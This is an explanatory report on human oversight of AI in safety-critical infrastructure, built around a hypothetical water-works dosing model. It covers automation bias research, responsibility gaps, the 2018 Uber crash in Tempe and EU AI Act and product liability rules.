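Most of the recent figures come from medicine, where researchers can show many people the same case with the same wrong answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

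Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated, and its error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. People might do worse with a more reliable system, because those who have never seen an aid fail check it less.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a much smaller effect. Wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. The smaller effect may be partly because participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Where there is time, an operator could likewise enter a dose before seeing the model's figure.

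Automation bias can occur even when the task is easy. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and the simulated AI was wrong about those that were 60% dark. People working alone got 4% of these wrong, while people using the AI got 35% wrong, or 32% if the researchers had warned them that it made errors. People seem to have learned the AI's mistake, and the warning made more difference later. In the second phase, the error rate on the same kind of pattern was 24% among those who had used the AI without a warning, 15% among those who had used it with one, and 6% among those who had never used it.

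### Do a person and an AI do better together?

Even if an operator misses many of the model's errors, the two together may still do better than the model alone or the operator alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers to see how often each happens. They express the results in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

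| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than whichever of the two would have done better alone. The update covers almost entirely different studies from the 2024 analysis by the same researchers, which makes the agreement between them more convincing. The evidence is still weaker than the number of papers suggests, because only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone and the results vary enormously between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

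The update includes only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so it might well not cover an ordinary dosing model. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, so it is probably the better guide to a water works, and its result is slightly less discouraging.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven medical studies and finds that experts working with an AI outperformed both the experts alone and the AI alone in only three. The AI corrected enough of the experts' errors in all seven. In the four studies where the combination fell short, the AI was already better than the unaided experts, and the combination failed because the experts did not correct enough of the AI's errors.

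Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but caution that this comparison does not establish a cause. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic 2024 result comes from paying too little attention to how people learn. This criticism seems fair for operators, who may work with the same model for years and can see a few hours later what the residual did.

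Average test scores are also a poor measure of the supervision a control room needs. Tests usually weight all errors equally, but an asset owner may keep an operator mainly to catch the rare error that would poison somebody.

### When is review worth having?

A simple inequality takes the difference in cost into account. Let *e* be the share of the AI component's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the operator catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. Leaving delay aside, review helps when

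*e* · *c* · (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *e*) · *f* · (cost of a wrongful override)

Human review can cause harm as well as prevent it, because operators sometimes override correct decisions. Suppose a dosing model is wrong 1% of the time, and the operator catches 60% of its errors and overrides 2% of its correct doses. Out of 10,000 doses, the operator catches 60 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. Review therefore reduces total harm only if a missed error does more than 198 ÷ 60 = 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful override.

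That test is easy to pass on an ordinary day. Rejecting a good dose wastes some chlorine, while missing a bad one can make people ill. But the answer varies considerably with the numbers.

| Situation | *e* | *c* | *f* | A missed error must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 60% | 2% | 3.3 times a wrongful override |
| Operator catches fewer errors | 1% | 35% | 2% | 5.7 times |
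| Model makes a tenth of the errors | 0.1% | 60% | 2% | 33 times |
| Same better model, and operator overrides a tenth as often | 0.1% | 60% | 0.2% | 3.3 times |
| Storm outside the training data | 20% | 60% | 2% | 0.13 times |

The 35% in the second row is roughly the rate at which Skitka's students resisted wrong instructions. In the third row, the operator is the same but the model is better, so review is ten times harder to justify: there are fewer errors to catch and just as many correct doses that the operator could wrongly override. In the storm, review is worthwhile even if a wrongful override does seven times as much harm as a missed error. An owner could reasonably let the model run alone in familiar conditions and call in the operator when the river looks unlike anything in the training data.

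The inequality assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong dose then picks a right one, which is doubtful in a storm. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, though an operator is more likely to spot an absurd dose than a plausible one. If checking takes long enough to matter, the right-hand side needs a term for that delay for every output reviewed. Finally, *c* and *f* are hard to change separately, because an operator who becomes more suspicious of the model will catch more errors but also reject more good doses.

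The biggest difficulty is that owners rarely know the model's error rate, *e*, or the share of its errors that the operator catches, *c*. They can estimate *e* by comparing the model's past outputs with what happened. They can learn *c* only if somebody counts the errors that the operator missed, including harmless ones that nobody noticed at the time.

### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured in the first year may not hold in later years. To notice a wrong dose, the operator needs some idea of the right one, and Bainbridge observed that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

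Long-term measurements of this decline in working control rooms are hard to find. Some students in Manzey's experiment struggled to return to manual control, but they had used their aid only during the experiment. Their difficulty illustrates the effect of losing track of a process, but it doesn't show how years of not using manual skills affect a career operator.

In the nearest field study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

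The doctors are an imperfect comparison for plant operators. Spotting a growth on a screen is closer to monitoring than to manual control, but the doctors still held the instrument every day, while an operator whose model sends the dose straight to the controller gets no practice at dosing. The operator's loss of skill could be larger, and it would also affect whether staff could run the plant by hand.

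### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concludes from findings like these that many human oversight policies do harm. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, so flawed systems remain unsafe. The policies still make those systems easier to adopt, because an agency can assure the public that a human decides. The agency and its supplier then face less scrutiny, and the person overseeing the system may take the blame.

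*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises the related concern that an AI system can redirect the attention and confidence of judges, doctors and caseworkers even though they keep the final decision. The law requires little oversight of this risk. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act obliges providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail.

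Green was writing about governments' decisions, many of them about individual people, where an error such as a wrongly refused benefit may never come to light. Errors in control systems can be easier to detect. A wrong dose, for example, changes the residual, which an analyser can measure. An asset owner therefore has evidence about its model's errors that a benefits office often lacks.

Green's objection still applies to any owner that cites its operator as a safeguard without knowing how many errors the operator catches. He would require an institution to show that the proposed oversight works before it adopts a system. A water works would then have to produce figures for *c* and *f* and say how rough they are.

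### What improves the catch rate?

The right kind of training helps a little. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of instruction. Students told only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

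The same experiment tested two popular safeguards, a second crew member and the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither made a difference to either kind of error. An owner who adds a second signature to each approval may therefore not double the protection.

Practice with failures looks more promising than lectures about them. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed behaviour more strongly than a run of good performance. Bainbridge recommended simulators, or a short period of manual control in every shift. Because simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, she also wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems.

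Independent sensors can also help catch errors. If the water works has a second chlorine analyser whose readings never reach the model, a bad input to the model cannot corrupt that check as well. But the students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges and followed the aid anyway. The sensor will do more good if it automatically triggers an alarm or a switch to a simpler fallback. Bainbridge similarly concluded that rare faults in general have to be detected by automatic alarms, but she also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working.

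Test errors are the most direct way to find out what the operator catches. The owner occasionally inserts a wrong recommendation, blocks it from reaching the pump, and records whether the operator objects. Airport screening software similarly shows staff images of weapons that are not in the bag. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer. In the inequality, test errors could raise *f* along with *c*.

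Running the tests in a simulator would avoid most of that harm. It would also fit researchers' advice in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) to evaluate the AI and its users together and include cases in which the AI performs badly. It is unclear how much such tests increase the share of errors that supervisors catch in a control room.

The best evidence from a simulated control room concerns alarms in a formaldehyde plant. Ranking the alarms by priority significantly reduced errors during the alarm flood, but the AI tool did not. Ranking made no difference to the error rate in simpler faults, which set off few alarms. Even in the flood, it did not solve every problem. Amazu and colleagues report that a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none did.

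Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether airline pilots in simulated flights would check automation more carefully if they had to answer for the result. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

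## Who is answerable when nobody fully controlled the outcome?

After the storm at the water works, everyone involved could offer a reasonable excuse. The operator could not tell that the recommended dose was too low that day. The developer had never seen the river, the integrator had connected the model as the contract required, and the manager had trusted the supplier's test results. If all these excuses are valid, nobody is to blame for people falling ill. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether AI creates one.

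### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. As long as a machine behaves as its manual describes, the person operating it has control and is responsible for the results. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

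Occasionally nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, it is nobody's fault, and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
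2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour, which depends partly on what it learns in use. The people who run it cannot either, because no manual can describe that behaviour in advance.
3. Supervision does not restore control when the machine has more information than the supervisor or acts too fast.
4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody meets the condition for responsibility.
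5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It therefore has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually serve the building well, but the manufacturer could not have foreseen this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its design rather than defects.

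### How well do the premises hold?

The claim about prediction is most convincing for products that keep learning in service, as RLCore's does. It is weaker for a dosing model that the supplier trains, tests and then leaves alone. An engineer can run that model on ten years of river records, storms included, and see what doses it recommends, even though nobody can read the reasons for a dose in its internal numbers. Matthias accepts that people can learn how a trained network behaves by testing it, but he replies that good statistics do not rule out an error in a particular case. That is also true of pumps. Engineers may know what share of pumps fail each year without knowing which will fail on a given day, and the owner is still responsible for keeping a spare.

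An owner can also control a machine without predicting what it will do. Upper and lower limits in the ordinary controller apply regardless of what the model has learned. These limits don't catch every bad decision, because some are plausible enough to fall within sensible limits, as the dose in the storm example did.

The premise about supervision is the best supported. The operator of the 60-second reactor had no time to check the diagnosis, and experiments show that people miss many machine errors even when they have time.

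The weakest claim for a waterworks is that society cannot do without learning machines. A company that buys a dosing model could have kept setting doses by hand, so a regulator can ask why it didn't. The claim is stronger for a grid that needs balancing within milliseconds.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise and about what a responsible person has to know. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer when they crash, but we blame them because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Similarly, a manager who installed a dosing model without asking about storms may not have known about the fatal dose, but may still have known enough to ask. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, though it may be the main one for the people who drank the water.

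### Four gaps at the water works

Matthias is concerned mainly with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only one of at least four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

They call the first culpability, which means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or could control. The excuses after the storm create a gap in culpability. People who can always find a legitimate excuse also have less reason to be careful in the future.

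Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain oneself to other people. Suppose a neighbour who fell ill asks why the operator accepted that dose. If the operator can say only that the screen showed it, the neighbour learns what happened but not why the dose seemed right. The same problem can arise even when nothing goes wrong, if the next shift asks why the dose changed at three in the morning and nobody knows. This happens partly because the model is opaque and partly because suppliers often hide how their products work from customers for commercial reasons.

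Public accountability, in Bovens's sense, is a public body's duty to explain itself to a forum. When operators chose the dose, the discretion lay with employees whom a regulator could question. Using a model moves much of that discretion to data analysts, often at private companies with no duty to answer to the public. A resident of Hwaseong with a complaint about the water shouldn't have to work out which company in BizData's consortium to approach, because K-water owns the works and can answer for it, provided its own staff understand what the consortium built.

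Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, and people can fail in it in two ways. Some do not realise that the duty is theirs, like the integrator who keeps a supplier's default limit because they assume there was a reason for it. Others realise it but lack the ability or the will to act. A manager may know that somebody should test the model on storm data, yet have no one qualified to do it and a launch date to meet. Gaps in active responsibility probably most deserve an asset owner's attention, because the owner can still close them before anyone is hurt.

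### Is there really a gap?

In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a bad outcome without any of them contributing enough to deserve the blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is older than machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI creates new versions of it, with more contributors and more opacity.

The storm example supports them. If the water works had used a printed table of doses, compiled by a consultant from a few dry years, instead of AI, the residual would still have fallen, and the operator, consultant and manager could have made much the same excuses. But anyone reading the table could have seen that it didn't cover storm conditions, whereas the model's figure gave no sign of this limit.

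In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, describing moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. That seems plausible over decades, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whom to question now.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will cause some harms for which nobody is culpable, but see nothing new in this. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society tolerates that if the engineers made the risk as low as the technology allowed, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves open who decides what proper care is. Engineers who set their own standard may honestly conclude that they met it. For this reason, courts judging medical negligence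 have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions. Engineers and regulators agree fairly well on what care a bridge requires, which is not yet true of learned dosing models.

A more practical reply is that somebody always answers for the choice to deploy the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, can fairly be blamed if it kills someone. They are less sure about blaming developers, who have less say in such decisions. On this view, the water company cannot use the model's opacity as an excuse, because it accepted that opacity when it bought the model. But this holds only if the company knew or should have known of the danger. If it had tested the model against every storm on record and a worse one then arrived, deploying it may have been reasonable, and there might be nobody to blame.

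People may still owe an explanation for an outcome that nobody fully controlled. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and leave. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not stop. More generally, Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and were obliged to guard against that type of harm. Neither condition requires fault. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, its engineers, testers, safety consultants and users may all meet both conditions, so he thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

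Kiener admits that abundance creates its own problems, because nobody can realistically hold all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. As a possible solution, he suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, which allows others to hold them answerable without treating them unfairly.

A water company could decide who is answerable before anything goes wrong. One manager would sign for the dosing model when it enters service, and the company would give that manager's name to the regulator. People who fell ill would then know whom to ask. Signing would not make the manager guilty of whatever the model did, nor would it excuse the supplier. The arrangement is fair only if the manager has the authority to refuse the model, since otherwise the company has just chosen in advance who will take the blame.

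Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of choices in which every option is bad. Deciding which districts lose power in a shortage might be one of these choices. The operator on shift could well be glad to hand it over, though a person would still have to answer for the machine's priorities.

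### Meaningful human control

Designers can also try to prevent responsibility gaps, an aim usually called meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that the term still has no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a version with two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, not only to the software.

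Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. At the water works, the main reason is that the water should be safe to drink, and the facts include the temperature and the amount of organic matter in the river. The model doesn't need moral rules of its own. If an operator raises the dose after a hospital reports infections, the arrangement has responded through the operator rather than the model.

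Good results alone do not prove that a system uses the right information. In a demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, an image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A dosing model could likewise learn to raise doses in July rather than when the water is warm, and it would perform well until an unusually warm October.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also know that others can legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to act accordingly. The requirement is not met if one person has the technical knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility.

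A control room could satisfy tracking but fail tracing. The model receives good data on organic matter and raises the dose when a storm arrives, and an alarm sounds if the residual still falls. The developer knows the model becomes unreliable when the river is close to freezing, but assumes the water company is responsible for how it is used. The operators, who know they will have to answer for the water, believe the model works in all weather. The system works well until the river nears freezing in January, and nobody is in a position to see the problem coming.

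A second control room has the opposite fault. Its chief engineer trained the model, knows that the training data included no storms, and has told the regulator that she will answer for the results. But the model has no sensor for organic matter, and the night operator cannot change the dose without a password that only the engineer holds. When a storm comes during the night shift, the dose does not change. The system satisfies tracing, because the engineer understands its limits and her own responsibility, but it fails tracking, because it does not respond to the reason for having it. The regulator can easily identify whom to question, but this does little to help the people who drank the water.

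The two conditions are more useful as questions for a design review than as a pass-or-fail test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that further work must show how far the approach closes the gaps, and their theory sets no threshold for how much knowledge or responsiveness is enough. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. If the company's finance department wanted to save chlorine and the model saved it, the system tracked the finance department's reasons very well. Before people can apply the test, they have to make the moral judgement that public health comes first.

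### The moral crumple zone

One purpose of tracing is to prevent scapegoating. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, described a common form of scapegoating that she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The person blamed is usually the one closest to the machine when it failed, even if they had little real control over it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, both involving conventional automation rather than AI.

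The operator of the 60-second reactor is in this position, able to approve a response but not to check it. If the response was wrong, an investigator who looks only at the log will see that a qualified person approved it and conclude that the cause was human error. But the people who left so little time for the decision had far more control over the outcome. The company may have added the approval step to keep a human responsible.

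Some people in a control room do deserve blame. An operator who sleeps through an alarm is not a scapegoat merely because a manager also did something wrong. To distinguish deserved blame from scapegoating, an investigator has to find out whether the person had the time, information and authority to act, and what everyone else did to make the failure more likely.

### The crash in Tempe

In the best-known case of this kind, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and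 Pedestrian* (2019).

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 45 miles per hour, the car would cover a little over 100 metres in that time. The system classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver to do that. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving.

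The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put near the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). It also found contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about the complacency that automation tends to produce. It had removed the second person from its test cars, which left the remaining driver with more to do, and it rarely used the means it had to review drivers' behaviour. Arizona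 had not overseen the testing adequately, and Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement, had crossed outside a crosswalk. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the failings of both the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem".

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

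Herzberg's death does not fit Matthias's argument well. The driving system had to recognise objects for itself, so this was a failure of AI in the relevant sense. But the NTSB's findings concern limits that Uber should have planned for and decisions that people at Uber made, not anything the car had learned on the road. Investigators found plenty of people who had something to answer for, which is much closer to the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes.

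The driver is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Unlike the reactor's operator, she had a real chance to act. NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. The television show is another reason not to call her simply a scapegoat. But Uber had made her attention the last safeguard and then seldom checked whether she was attentive. The prosecution may have been justified and still have addressed only a small part of why the crash happened.

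Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reach a similar conclusion through tracking. The car's behaviour also reflected Uber's plan to develop an unfinished system on public roads and Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. They think Uber and Arizona therefore both bear some moral blame and both owe an explanation to Herzberg's family and the public. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests, so before the crash nobody had the job of asking Uber how it would keep its drivers alert. A better algorithm would not have filled this gap in public accountability.

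A single crash cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed, and a test car differs from a control room, where operators often work with colleagues, follow written procedures and have minutes to respond. Uber's staffing decision is easier to compare with decisions made for control rooms. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. If a water company installs a dosing model and then cuts the night shift from two operators to one, an investigator should ask who approved the cut and what they expected the remaining operator to notice.

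## Who is legally liable: the asset owner, the supplier or the person at the console?

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash in Tempe, so no court decided how much the company owed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver separately. Regulators set duties in advance and fine companies that neglect them, civil courts order compensation, and criminal courts punish. A company that avoids one kind of liability can still face the others.

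The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules for AI components, but it does not give injured people a right to compensation. They have to rely on product liability law, which the EU has just rewritten, or on national negligence rules.

### Which AI components are high-risk?

The Act puts its main duties only on high-risk AI systems. An AI component can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under other EU law, such as a lift or some pressure equipment. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants are not on that second list, so the AI in the 60-second reactor would be high-risk only if it were a safety component of equipment that needs an outside assessment. "Road traffic" covers roads and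 signals but not cars and lorries, which have their own approval rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A component used only for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not otherwise qualify.

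The chlorine model seems to qualify, because people can fall ill if it sets too low a dose. Its supplier could describe it as a tool for saving chemicals, which sounds like optimisation. The supplier might also argue that the ordinary controller's limits would stop any dangerous dose, but the bad dose in the storm was within those limits.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower, and date from May, before the Omnibus was final. They count a component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Chlorine protects the people who drink the water, not the pipes, so a strict reader might leave the dosing model out. The Omnibus should prevail over the draft because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *Draft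 Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The draft also limits the infrastructure list to owners that a member state has designated as critical entities under a 2022 directive. The same dosing model could therefore be high-risk at one water works and not at another. A supplier may not know whether an owner is designated, because owners don't have to disclose their status. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that an owner can demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents without giving the reason.

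The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that forecasts electricity demand and one that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems.

The Commission's examples for power grids are harder to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only enriches the operator's decision. Adding a human check can therefore exempt a product from the rules that require human checks to be effective. The Commission also excludes a tool that warns of coming outages from the high-risk category, partly because a false warning creates no outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, and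 many of Skitka's students made errors when a warning failed to come.

### What providers and deployers must do

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. At the water works, the supplier would normally be the provider and the water company the deployer, but a water company that trains its own model is both.

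| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to act (Article 26) |
| Instructions | Write them, including the system's known limits | Follow them |
| Data | Use suitable data for training and testing | Keep the input data it controls relevant and representative |
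| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Monitor it, suspend its use if it is dangerous, and inform the provider and the authorities |

For most infrastructure on the list, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. National authorities can fine either party up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. (For smaller companies the lower figure applies.)

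Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider can build in the means for this or tell the deployer what to put in place. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee the system and to support them.

If the dosing model's screen shows how far today's river water differs from the training data, the supplier has given operators a real means of oversight. If the water company then cuts the night shift to one operator, who also has to answer every pump alarm, the company is responsible for the failure of oversight. The operator of the 60-second reactor, by contrast, has no time to check a response before approving it. Training would not make that oversight effective, so if the Act applied, the supplier would have to defend the design.

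Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could train its operators, give them an override button and still not know whether they notice one bad dose in three or two in three. Authorities could read "effectively" as requiring some evidence of this, but until they or the courts do, it is much easier for a company to document oversight than to make it effective.

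The Act also gives the people who drink the water few rights. Someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation from the deployer, but not if the system is used in critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure systems are also exempt from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers must carry out.

### When the owner becomes the provider

*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways a deployer can take over the provider's duties: relabelling the system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. The water company would be relabelling the system if it put its own name on a supplier's high-risk dosing model.

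Modification is harder to judge. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the supplier assessed the model assuming that customers would retrain it every spring within stated limits, the supplier remains the provider after that retraining. If the company's own data team retrains the model on unusual data and removes a warning, the company probably becomes the provider.

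Repurposing may be the easiest to do by accident. For example, an engineer might connect a forecasting tool to the dosing controller and use its forecast as a set point, although the tool was sold only to inform operators. The company may then be the provider of a high-risk system and be legally required to have a risk assessment, technical documents and a design for human oversight, none of which it has.

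When this happens, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help. Under the European Union's Omnibus, that means providing technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Suppliers that refuse can be fined. A supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably do this, since it takes only one sentence in a manual.

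### What applies in December 2026

Very little of this is legally binding yet. The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The EU's separate machinery regulation will set AI requirements for machinery by then.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. A supplier that wants to comply early has to work out much of the detail for itself.

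Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit by that date can keep selling identical ones. Industrial components last so long that some water works may run exempt systems into the 2040s. It is unclear whether retraining a system on new data counts as a significant change of design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of the exemption, but this deadline may or may not apply to a water company owned by a city.

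Providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

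The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which ends a long argument over whether intangible software could be legally "defective". A person who falls ill can therefore claim against the dosing model's supplier without having bought anything from it. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that people can now also claim for psychological harm. Only individuals can claim, so the water company cannot use the directive to recover its own losses, which remain a matter of contract or national law.

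A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product left its control. That defence no longer works when the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A supplier of a model that learns in service is therefore much less able to argue, as Matthias's lift manufacturer might, that the machine learned its bad behaviour after it was sold.

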